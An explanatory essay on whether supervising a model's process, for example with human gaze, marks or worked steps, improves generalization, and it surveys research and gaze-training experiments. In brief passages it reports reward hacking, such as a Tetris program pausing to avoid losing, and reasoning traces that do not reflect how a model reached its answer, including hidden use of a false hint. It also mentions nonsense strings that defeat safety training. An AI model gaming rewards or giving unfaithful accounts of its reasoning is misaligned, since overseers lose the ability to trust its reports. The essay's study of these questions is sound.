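# Does training a model to process information like a human improve generalization?

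## Supervising the answer and supervising the method

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on examples paired with right answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show or word problems with the final number. The model produces an answer, a formula called the loss measures how wrong it is, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. In outcome supervision, the loss depends only on the final answer. Process supervision adds a signal about how the model should reach its answer, such as where a person looked in the photograph or what steps a teacher would write down. Researchers hope this improves generalization, meaning performance on data the model did not train on, especially data unlike the training data.

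Papers on reasoning often use "process supervision" to mean supervision of each written step of a solution, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) do in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. This is step-level supervision, one of several forms of process supervision.

Most real systems combine supervision of the answer with supervision of the method. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organisation Ought, illustrates the range with a search engine. Engineers can tune the whole engine on users' ratings of the results. Or they can break "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a separate component on each. They can also combine these approaches by training the separate components and then using users' ratings to tune a few remaining parameters. The essay also gives an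 example without machine learning, in which engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although they had no track record of similar telescopes to rely on.

Outcome supervision doesn't constrain how a model reaches its answers. For example, MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go and chess, contains a component that looks like a model of the game. Training tunes all the components together for reward, so, as Ought points out, that component need not represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

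### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

Leaving the method open can hurt generalization when some of the rules that fit the training data fail on new data, as is often the case. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere.

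A rule like this is a shortcut. It gives right answers on the training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. Shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that miss cows on a beach because they rely heavily on grass as a cue. They also describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and then relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

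An in-distribution test uses new pictures from the same source as the training data. It cannot expose a shortcut, because the incidental correlation holds in those pictures too. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differs from the training data in some stated way, and the kind of difference matters a good deal.

The harshest version reverses the correlation in the test data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built images containing one or two crosses and a small box whose corner position indicated the class, then swapped the corners in the test images. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0, while guessing would have scored 0.5. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

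A new dataset for the same task, drawn from a different source, is a milder and more realistic shift. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests for language models, combines such datasets with small edits that change a sentence's meaning ("one dog" becomes "three dogs") and artificial sentences that probe single abilities, such as handling negation. In vision, the counterpart is a new scene, like the cow on the beach. In reasoning, it is often a longer problem, which a model can't solve by matching the outlines of familiar short problems.

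### What people supply, and where a loss can use it

Researchers have tried many kinds of human signal. One is the rationale, a reason a person gives for a label, either by marking the input or by writing sentences.

| Signal | What a person provides | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Fixations, the points where the eyes rest, from an eye tracker | Attention weights, output text |
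| Marked regions or words | A mask over the parts that matter, or over those that should not | Attention weights, input gradients, hidden representations |
| Written explanation | A sentence or two justifying the label | Output text |
| Worked solution | Every step on the way to the answer | Output text |
| Step labels | A verdict on each step the model wrote | Scores or rewards for output text |
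| Similarity judgments | Which items in a set are most alike | Hidden representations |

None of these is a clean record of good method. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) note that fixations partly reflect limits of human perception and memory that models do not share; people look back at a chart so they don't have to remember it. Researchers also have to interpret gaze data before they can train a model on it. Some merge the fixations into a heat map, and others keep their order. Sarch and colleagues had a second model turn the fixations into written steps that point at places in the image.

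Marks can be cheap or expensive. Joshi and colleagues compare marks made separately on each training sentence with a single word list for the whole task, which costs far less and is cruder. For step labels, the annotators working with Uesato and colleagues picked out the first serious mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counted as wrong. (A model that learns from such labels to score new steps is a process reward model.)

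Most of these signals enter training through one formula:

L = L_task + λ · L_process

L_task is the ordinary loss on answers. L_process measures how far the model's process is from the human one, and the number λ sets how much that distance counts. When λ is zero, only outcome supervision remains. The hard part is deciding what to measure as "the model's process".

In many networks, numbers called *attention weights* set how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage. They are easy to compare with a heat map of gaze, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that a large weight means a large influence on the answer.

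*Hidden representations* are the lists of numbers a network computes between input and answer. Viviano and colleagues run each image through the network twice, once whole and once with the pixels outside an expert's mask shuffled, and penalize any difference between the two hidden representations. When the human data are similarity judgments, the loss instead favors similar representations for things that people find alike.

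*Output text* is the simplest place to supervise the method. The model learns to write the steps or the explanation the same way it learns to write anything else.

*Input gradients* need more explaining. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel says how fast the output would change if someone nudged that pixel. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark the features that should be irrelevant, and then penalize the model for being sensitive to them:

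L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over examples, k over classes and d over input features; ŷ is the predicted probability, y is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, and θ stands for the weights. The first term trains the model to give right answers. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 where the person marked feature d of example n as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only the marked features add to the penalty. The last term is plain regularization, which limits how closely the model fits its training data, in this case by keeping the weights small.

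Ross and colleagues penalize sensitivity to features marked irrelevant rather than rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be, and it should be small when the model classifies an example with confidence. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because human marks can be imprecise.

They tried it on handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. In training, the shade of the patch gave away the digit; in the test it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test. With the patches marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to what the same network reaches on digits without patches, about 96%. (Results on real images are a good deal more mixed.)

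Developers normally choose λ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this check favours values that let the model use it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the answer term and the penalty are about equal in size. If λ₁ is far larger than that, the answer term has almost no effect and the model does no better than guessing.

### An example with two features

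The whole mechanism fits in a classifier with two weights. Suppose the label is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow". The object feature has strength 1, so it equals the label. The background feature has strength 2, so in training it equals twice the label. The classifier computes

score = w₁ · object + w₂ · background

and answers "cow" when the score is positive. Training aims for a score equal to the label, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, ends at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, and for that pair the weights are in proportion to the strengths of the features: w₁ = 1/5 = 0.2 and w₂ = 2/5 = 0.4. On a training picture of a cow the object contributes 0.2 to the score and the background 0.8.

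If the backgrounds are reversed, a cow scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and a picture without a cow scores +0.6, so every answer is wrong. The same classifier does better on other shifts. Against a neutral background (strength 0), a cow scores 0.2 and every answer is right. With backgrounds assigned by coin toss, half the answers are right. Saying that a classifier "fails out of distribution" therefore means little unless we specify the distribution.

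Suppose a person marks the background as irrelevant. In a linear model, the input gradient of the score is the weight, so the penalty is λw₂². Minimizing w₁² + (1 + λ)w₂² while fitting the training data gives w₁ = (1 + λ)/(5 + λ) and w₂ = 2/(5 + λ).

| Penalty | Object weight | Background weight | Cow's score in training | Cow's score, background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.60 |
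| λ = 1 on background | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| λ = 15 on background | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| λ = 15 on object | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1 | −0.97 |

The light penalty on the background makes the classifier more human-like, in that it relies less on grass, but it still gets every reversed picture wrong. The heavy penalty restores the right answers, which happens only when λ passes 3.

In the last row, the person marked the wrong feature. The method and the size of the penalty are the same, but the classifier now ignores the cow almost completely. Training scores are perfect in all four rows, so no in-distribution test would reveal the mistake. Ross and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on a toy image task that two rules could solve. Penalizing the pixels behind one rule made the network use the other, which seemed harder to learn, and accuracy was lower until the training set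 was large enough.

If the penalty falls equally on both weights, the solution stays at 0.2 and 0.4, so in this example all of the benefit comes from knowing which feature to mark. But Ross and colleagues cite older work on real networks in which shrinking the gradients for every input feature improved generalization without any human marks. A gain from human annotations might therefore come from ordinary regularization. A random-signal control tests for this by running the same training method with random, shuffled or irrelevant annotations. Sarch and colleagues, for instance, include a version in which each image is paired with the gaze record from another image.

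### Human-like, valid, used

"Reasoning like a human" combines three properties, and a process can have some of them without the others. It can resemble a human's process. It can be valid, meaning that its steps or evidence support the answer. It can also be what the model uses, so that changing the process would change the answer. The classifier in the last row of the table follows the person's marks and uses the feature the person left unmarked, but that feature is bad evidence for the answer.

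A model can describe a valid method for solving a problem while using a different one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal computation of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. It found parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the sum and another its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is a valid, human-like way to do the sum but not the one it used.

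In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the steps in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, are valid from whether the model uses them to reach that answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm works out the hypotenuse, 13, and adds the sides to get 30. If the question includes a false hint that the sides sum to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint. The earlier steps are still correct, but the hint determined the answer. A model also sometimes writes that the hypotenuse is 16 but continues with 13 and gets the right answer, even though following the written steps would have led to a wrong one.

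Research on explanations distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, because that measures plausibility. Similarly, a human mark or explanation used as training data records what a person would rely on and carries no information about what the model relies on. Training on it can change what the model relies on only through the quantity the loss acts on. A penalty on input gradients acts directly on the model's sensitivity to its input, though only for small changes. Training on explanation text may leave the way the model reaches its answer unchanged.

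Finding out what a model uses takes an experiment. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stop a trace before and after a step, let the model finish many times from each point, and compare how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in almost the same words. One of these steps made no difference to the final answer, but in the other the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and that step raised the probability of the final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%.

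Even with experiments, there is no single agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats how to validate it as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

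## Four views of what human-like training does

Researchers who add human process data to training disagree about what it does to a model. Some expect it to steer the model away from shortcuts. Others credit the gains to regularization and expect random annotations to work about as well. People who study written reasoning warn that a model can learn to write human-looking steps while reaching its answers another way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), argues that building human methods into AI systems eventually holds them back.

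### Protection from shortcuts

This argument starts from the claim that different methods can produce the same right answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training setup underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They varied only arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, and got models with the same in-distribution accuracy that behaved quite differently on harder tests. Geirhos and colleagues note that many shortcuts come from real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Very large datasets contain these regularities too, so collecting more data doesn't reliably help.

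Some theoretical work suggests that outcomes reveal more about the method than this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare reinforcement learning from one total score per attempt with reinforcement learning from a score for every step. They prove that learning from totals is no harder statistically, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Roughly, if two attempts differ only in their last step and one scores higher, the difference must come from that step. With enough overlapping attempts, a least-squares fit can estimate what each step contributes. The error in the estimated value of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, is then at most about

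H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of scored attempts, |R| the number of candidate scoring rules and δ the probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation to how often the data contain that step there. If the data never contain a step that the new policy takes, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

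The theorem weakens the case for protection less than it might seem to. It assumes that the total score is the sum of the step scores, which is false when a bad method happens to reach the right answer. It also gives no guarantee for situations missing from the training data, which is where shortcuts fail. Step scores alone don't fix this, because they depend on the same coverage. But a person who marks the grass as irrelevant adds knowledge that the labeled pictures may not contain.

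*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which rewarding only the outcome makes a model keep track of steps. A model gets a worked solution R, writes a thought Z about it, and predicts the outcome D. If Y stands for the correctness of each step, the result is roughly

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − (a term for prediction errors) − H(D | Y, R)

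The left side is how much the thought reveals about which steps are correct. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome is given only the solution, and H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain it remains once the correctness of every step is also known. So the thought must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess, the model still predicts it well, and the outcome depends closely on the steps. But if a superficial feature of R already predicts the outcome, the first term is close to zero and the guarantee disappears. The objection is therefore weakest when a shortcut exists, which is when people want the guarantee.

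The argument also requires that the features people rely on keep predicting the label when the data change. Ross and colleagues describe a case where expert knowledge would have helped. A model for prioritizing pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, because patients with asthma had received better care in the hospitals that supplied the data. In fact, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A hospital that used the model to decide who should get that care would have taken it away from patients with asthma, whose lower risk in the data depended on it.

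People use context too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, they recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. People also take plenty of shortcuts, like the student who learns a history chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam. Geirhos and colleagues also note that the human rule isn't always the one we want, since in medicine the aim may be to do better than doctors. These worries seem more serious for gaze, which reflects habits, than for marks an expert makes after thinking about what should matter.

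Finally, training has to transfer the human rule to the model. Ross and colleagues make this conditional: if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then constraining the explanations should change the behavior. A core premise of *Gaze-VLM* (2025) is that aligning a model's attention with human gaze improves performance. After gaze training, 68% of the model's ten most-attended image patches fell where people had looked, up from 42%. This shift in attention doesn't show that it caused the better answers.

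Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought make a different case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which set out the spectrum between process and outcome supervision. (Holden Karnofsky credits the idea of supervising process mainly to Paul Christiano, according to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*.) Their argument is mostly about tasks for which nobody has outcome data, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions. Developers can't wait thirty years for each training example, but they can break the task into short pieces and have people demonstrate and check each one.

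Their other reason is that capable systems will learn to game outcome measures. Geirhos and colleagues mention a small example, a Tetris program that paused the game so it could never lose.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that end-to-end training can nearly always improve a system on any single metric, but the parts lose the meaning their designers intended. Ought concedes that in vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones and did much better on standard benchmarks. The case for process is therefore strongest where no trustworthy metric exists.

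### Extra training pressure

The second view is that the annotations help, but their content hardly matters. This view comes from work on systems that answer questions about pictures. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) attributed the gains from human visual cues to regularization, because random cues produced similar gains.

On this view, a process loss competes with the answer loss, so a model trained on both fits its training answers less closely. Suppose the training answer to "What color are the bananas?" is nearly always "yellow", and the model has learned to give that answer without using the picture. If most bananas in the test pictures are green, anything that makes the model less confident in "yellow" can raise its score, even training on annotations that don't point at the bananas.

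This only works if the added pressure weakens the shortcut more than the intended rule, which isn't guaranteed. In the two-weight cow classifier, an equal penalty on both features left their balance unchanged. Pressure toward simpler functions could even strengthen the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that gradient descent already favors simple functions and that shortcuts often seem easier to learn than the intended solution. The regularization explanation is most plausible in cases like the bananas, where the model is consistently overconfident.

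A stronger claim is that the human content adds nothing at all. A tie between human and random annotations doesn't prove this, because the model's input may lack what the human annotations point to. Many question-answering systems receive a set of features extracted from the picture. If those features leave out the relevant object, telling the model to rely on that region can't help much, even if the person chose the right region. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that this flaw affected the usual tests, and found the human-guided methods much more effective after correcting for it.

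*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that real human gaze was a better training target for a robot's attention than generic rules for shaping attention. So the human content sometimes helps, though regularization could still account for most of the gain in many other systems.

### Surface resemblance

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking. The researchers say this text need not have any meaning a person could use, though it sometimes might. Their objection doesn't cover summaries written after the fact or the commands a model sends to other programs, which have to make sense to those programs.

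Kambhampati and colleagues begin by observing that text can sound like human thought without serving the same function. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 became known for writing "aha" partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" has usually just realized something, but they argue that R1 has no internal state that could change in this way, and that its next computation differs from the last only because the text now contains one more token (a word or piece of a word).

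That doesn't seem enough to show that the words do nothing, since the added text is part of the input to everything the model writes afterwards. Given the two nearly identical remarks in Du and colleagues' geometry example, it is reasonable to conclude that a reader can't tell from the wording which remarks matter.

Researchers have made this sort of mistake with animals, assuming that success at a task meant using the method they had in mind. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color, although rats have poor color vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint. The mistake is more tempting with a language model because the output looks like a description of the method.

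The argument also holds that reinforcement learning on final answers rewards whatever text comes before a correct answer, valid or not, and that training on human-written steps rewards the model for producing similar text. Neither directly rewards a match between the text and the computation that produces the answer. The information bound described earlier partly answers this by showing that outcome rewards can force a model's text to contain information about its subject. But that information could be in a form no person would recognise.

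If the meaning of the text isn't what helps, something else must explain why models do better when they write before answering. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA for which

P(model solves T, given T + PA) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

and training teaches the model to write such text for itself. Nothing in this inequality requires PA to be readable. Strings of apparent nonsense can get models to ignore their safety training, so unreadable text can certainly change what a model does. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments in which models learned from corrupted traces and still did well. They conclude that developers should optimize this text only for correct answers. Making it look human can cost accuracy, in their view, and gives users confidence that the answer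 hasn't earned.

This all applies to written steps. A penalty on input gradients doesn't create the same kind of gap between text and computation, although the model may satisfy the penalty in a way its designers didn't expect.

### A ceiling

The best-known argument against building in human methods is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which draws on the history of AI. Researchers often build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Later, progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from using more computation for search and learning instead.

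Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go two decades later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks these methods succeeded because computation keeps getting cheaper, and because human knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to use the extra computation.

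Sutton calls what researchers build in "how we think we think", which hints at another problem, that people may be wrong about how they think.

In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson describes one seventy-year period and need not hold for the next seventy. The comparison with process supervision is also loose. Most of the systems in the essay contained knowledge that researchers had programmed by hand, whereas a model trained on gaze or worked solutions still learns from data, and developers can remove the extra loss later. Sutton leaves open whether large language models are an example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge.

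Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a model that only imitates today's reasoning would inherit today's mistakes. A model trained to reproduce human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past those ideas by making predictions and running experiments. They also think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation.

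This is a strong argument against imitation alone, but a weaker one against using imitation as a starting point. Patel tells Sutton that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right, and rewards can then improve on them. Sutton replies that a starting belief is only useful if there is some way to check it, and that imitating text provides none. But he grants that mathematics is different because a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

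One of Silver and Sutton's own examples fits Patel's account rather well. AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. Sutton concedes that there is "never any reason" why starting from human knowledge has to be bad, but he complains that in practice researchers get attached to it and fail to move on.

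### Where the views conflict

Sutton agrees with the premise of the case for protection. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in training, and that nothing in it favors a solution that generalizes well. He thinks that when a model does generalize, it is because researchers kept adjusting things until it did. He wants better algorithms to replace these adjustments, while supporters of process supervision want to use what people know about the task.

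The two positions can also both be right at different times, since human guidance might protect a weak model from shortcuts but later limit a strong one. Part of a gain can come from regularization and part from the human content. The views conflict directly over whether the human content adds anything, which a control with a random signal can test.

The surface-resemblance view fits well with the regularization view but less well with the idea that human-like training imposes a ceiling. If a model copies the wording of human reasoning without adopting the method, the method's faults can't limit it. Any disadvantage would have to come from the wording itself, such as the need to write in ordinary sentences.

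Learning to use the right features can lower a model's in-distribution accuracy, so a drop is hard to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues expect a model that looks at the right things to improve on both training and test data, so they regard a sharp fall in training accuracy as a sign of regularization. But D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that aren't visible in the picture, so a classifier that ignores it can lose in-distribution accuracy even if it uses exactly the right features. When several rules fit the data equally well, as in the cow classifier, switching to a better one doesn't lower in-distribution accuracy.

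Experiments on closer imitation have a similar problem. Pani and colleagues found that gaze works best as soft supervision. A process loss with a large weight λ could do harm because people look in the wrong places, or because it leaves the answer loss with too little influence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary how human-like the signal is while keeping λ fixed.

Most of the entries below are inferences from each view's premises, because few proponents have stated predictions in this form.

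| View | Random-signal control | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy | Test of what the model relies on | Closer imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from shortcuts | Human annotations clearly beat random ones | Little change, or a fall if the shortcut carried extra information | Rises, most of all when the shortcut's correlation reverses | The model relies more on the features people used | Helps as long as people use features that survive the shift |
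| Extra training pressure | Random annotations do about as well | Often falls, because the model fits its training answers less closely | Rises if close fitting was the problem | No particular shift toward the features people used | No benefit from the resemblance itself |
| Surface resemblance | Corrupted traces in a consistent format do about as well | Can rise, because writing extra text helps | No gain that depends on the steps being valid | Changing a human-looking step often leaves the answer the same | More convincing text, with no better answers and possibly worse ones |
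| A ceiling | Human data win at first, and the advantage shrinks as models improve | Rises early, then levels off below what outcome training reaches | The same pattern, with human errors carried over to new problems | The model does use the human method, including its mistakes | Hurts once the model could find a better method by itself |

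## Does guiding where a model looks help in new scenes?

If human gaze steers a model away from shortcuts, a model trained with gaze should lose less accuracy than one trained without it when the scene changes. Doing better in familiar scenes doesn't show this, because gaze might just make the model better at the task. The few studies that test both familiar and changed scenes mostly find gains of similar size in each.

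### From eye movements to a training target

An eye tracker records where the eyes point many times a second. *Gaze-VLM*, a training method for vision-language models (which take in images and text and write text), blurs each recorded point into a soft spot and scales the resulting map so that its values add up to 1. A single point can mislead because the eyes may be jumping between fixations at that moment, so the method combines the points from the previous 200 milliseconds. Because the videos come from cameras that people wore, it also shifts the earlier points to follow the scene as the camera moves, and drops points from frames where the view has changed too much.

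The model divides each image into patches and gives every patch an attention weight. Adding up the gaze map within each patch gives a matching set of numbers for the same patches, and the process loss measures how far apart the two sets are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(A‖G) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · log(Aᵢ / Gᵢ)

Aᵢ is the model's attention to patch i, and Gᵢ is the share of human gaze that fell there. The divergence is zero when the two match. It isn't symmetric, so swapping A and G changes which mistakes are penalized most. Suppose an image has four patches, and a person looked at a hand and a cup (0.49 each) and hardly at the other two (0.01 each).

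| Model's attention | D(A‖G) | D(G‖A) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all on the cup (0.97) | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Spread evenly over the four patches | 1.27 | 0.60 |

*Gaze-VLM* uses D(A‖G), which mainly penalizes attention to places that people ignored. The robot studies described below use D(G‖A), which mainly penalizes too little attention to places where people looked.

After training, the model needs only ordinary images, without gaze data. Another approach is to mark the person's gaze point on the image, for instance with a crosshair. A model trained this way also needs the crosshair at test time, so another network has to predict where a person would look.

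### Object recognition in photographs

*Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) built the best-known early collection of human attention data with its own online game, ClickMe, instead of eye trackers. Players painted over the parts of a photograph that mattered most for recognising the object, while a network tried to name the object from the painted parts alone. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images.

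Linsley and colleagues first tested the painted maps on people. Volunteers had about half a second to decide whether a flashed picture contained an animal. When the ClickMe maps determined which pixels to show, the volunteers reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible. They needed the whole picture to reach their best accuracy when the maps came from Salicon, a dataset of people's mouse movements as they looked at pictures with no task in mind.

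The researchers then added an attention module to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and trained the module to match the ClickMe maps. The error rate on held-out images fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. Both figures are high partly because the networks trained on much less data than usual. The network's features also became more human-like, explaining 89% of the variation in the human maps, up from 64%, where 100% is the level of agreement between people. Rough boxes drawn around the objects helped less than the painted maps, so the detail in the maps seems to matter.

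The held-out images came from the same collection as the training images, so this gain was in-distribution. On photographs from another collection, the supervised network's attention overlapped much better with the objects (0.26 against 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the researchers didn't test whether the network classified those photographs better.

In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues, including two of the ClickMe researchers, compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less aligned with the features people use. They then developed the neural harmonizer, a method that trains a network's input gradients to resemble the ClickMe maps. It improved both accuracy and alignment, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence of how well a network handles new scenes.

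Training with real eye movements gave a worse result in the same year. In *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022) recorded people's gaze as they sorted photographs into twelve categories. They then retrained AlexNet, an older network, on images in which they had blurred the parts people hadn't looked at, about three quarters of each image. The network's attention became no more human-like, and its accuracy on sharp test images was 82.2%, compared with 88.3% after training on sharp images. When they instead blurred the parts people had looked at, accuracy was 81.1% and attention became less human-like.

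This seems to be a weak test of gaze supervision. The researchers trained the network on blurred pictures but tested it on sharp ones, which could explain the lower accuracy. They also froze the earlier layers, so the network could only learn to combine its existing features differently.

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on a vision transformer, a newer type of network built around attention. Knights used the Salicon maps to adjust only the attention weights, and trained a control model on maps shuffled between images. The correctly matched maps made attention more human-like than the shuffled ones did. For example, the original model's attention favored large objects over small ones, but after training on the matched maps it favored small ones, as people's attention does.

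Accuracy didn't change, either on ImageNet or on two harder tests. One of these adds distortions such as fog and noise to the images, and the other, ObjectNet, shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Knights presents this as good news, since the model became easier to interpret without losing accuracy. But the two harder tests do differ from ImageNet in real ways, and human-like attention didn't help the model generalize to them.

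One reason may be that training changed the model's attention only a little. Human attention was more concentrated than the model's, and training closed about a tenth of that gap. The Salicon maps may also be the wrong target, since they record what catches people's eye when they have no task. The ClickMe experiment had already found such maps much less useful to people trying to recognise something.

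The method's effect also depends on the type of network. When Knights applied an equivalent procedure to ResNet-50, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and its attention became less human-like.

### First-person video

People doing something with their hands tend to look at what they need next, so their gaze could be a more useful signal than gaze during free viewing. *Gaze-VLM* tests this on about 33 hours of video from 80 people wearing cameras and eye trackers. The models described what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds. The score measured how close each description was in meaning to a reference written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, with 1 as a perfect match.

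Across five models, gaze training raised the score for predicting the next action by 9 to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then tested the same models, without further training, on EGTEA+, a dataset of cooking videos that differed meaningfully from the training data. The gaze-trained models still did better, by 5 to 9 points for future actions and 3 to 6 for current ones.

But the advantage was smaller on the new videos in all ten comparisons. When predicting future actions, the ordinary models lost about 1 point on average on the new dataset, and the gaze-trained models lost about 3. So gaze training improved the models on both datasets but didn't make them more robust to the change. The small drop for the ordinary models also shows that the change was mild.

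The gain depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the gaze data. The model they tested most scored 0.651 when its target used a single gaze point per frame, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.653. Combining the points over 200 milliseconds raised the score to 0.751. Both targets used the same attention loss, so the lack of benefit from the single-point target is some evidence against the idea that any extra attention loss would have helped. Adding attention layers without gaze accounted for only about 2 points of the gain. The researchers didn't test shuffled gaze.

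### Robots

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, applied a similar loss to robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Robot training data rarely include eye tracking, so they used a separate network to predict where a person would look.

Pani and Yang's main test was LIBERO-Spatial, a simulation in which a robot arm has to find a bowl in one of ten places and put it on a plate. Gaze training raised the success rate from 85.9% to 95.5%. The policies had trained on the same kinds of scenes, and they describe the evaluation as in-domain. Two of the ten places account for more than four fifths of the net gain. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate, and from 70% to 100% when it was on a wooden cabinet. The gaze-trained policy did worse in two other places.

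The advantage on this benchmark grew from 9.6 points to 11.9 under different lighting and to 10.8 with reworded instructions, but shrank to 8 with one of the cameras blanked out. The lighting result is perhaps the best sign in any of these studies that gaze can make a model more robust, but it comes from a simulation and the extra benefit is only 2.3 points.

The GazeAct dataset, from Pani and colleagues, uses real human gaze and physical robots. Twenty people operated a robot remotely while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on its camera feed. The researchers compared policies trained with and without the gaze loss on 18 tasks, with 100 attempts per task for each policy. Half of the attempts used the same setup as training. In the other half, the researchers moved objects, changed the appearance of nearby things or added distractors that were not in the training data.

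| | Without gaze | With gaze | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setup | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 points |
| Changed scene | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 points |

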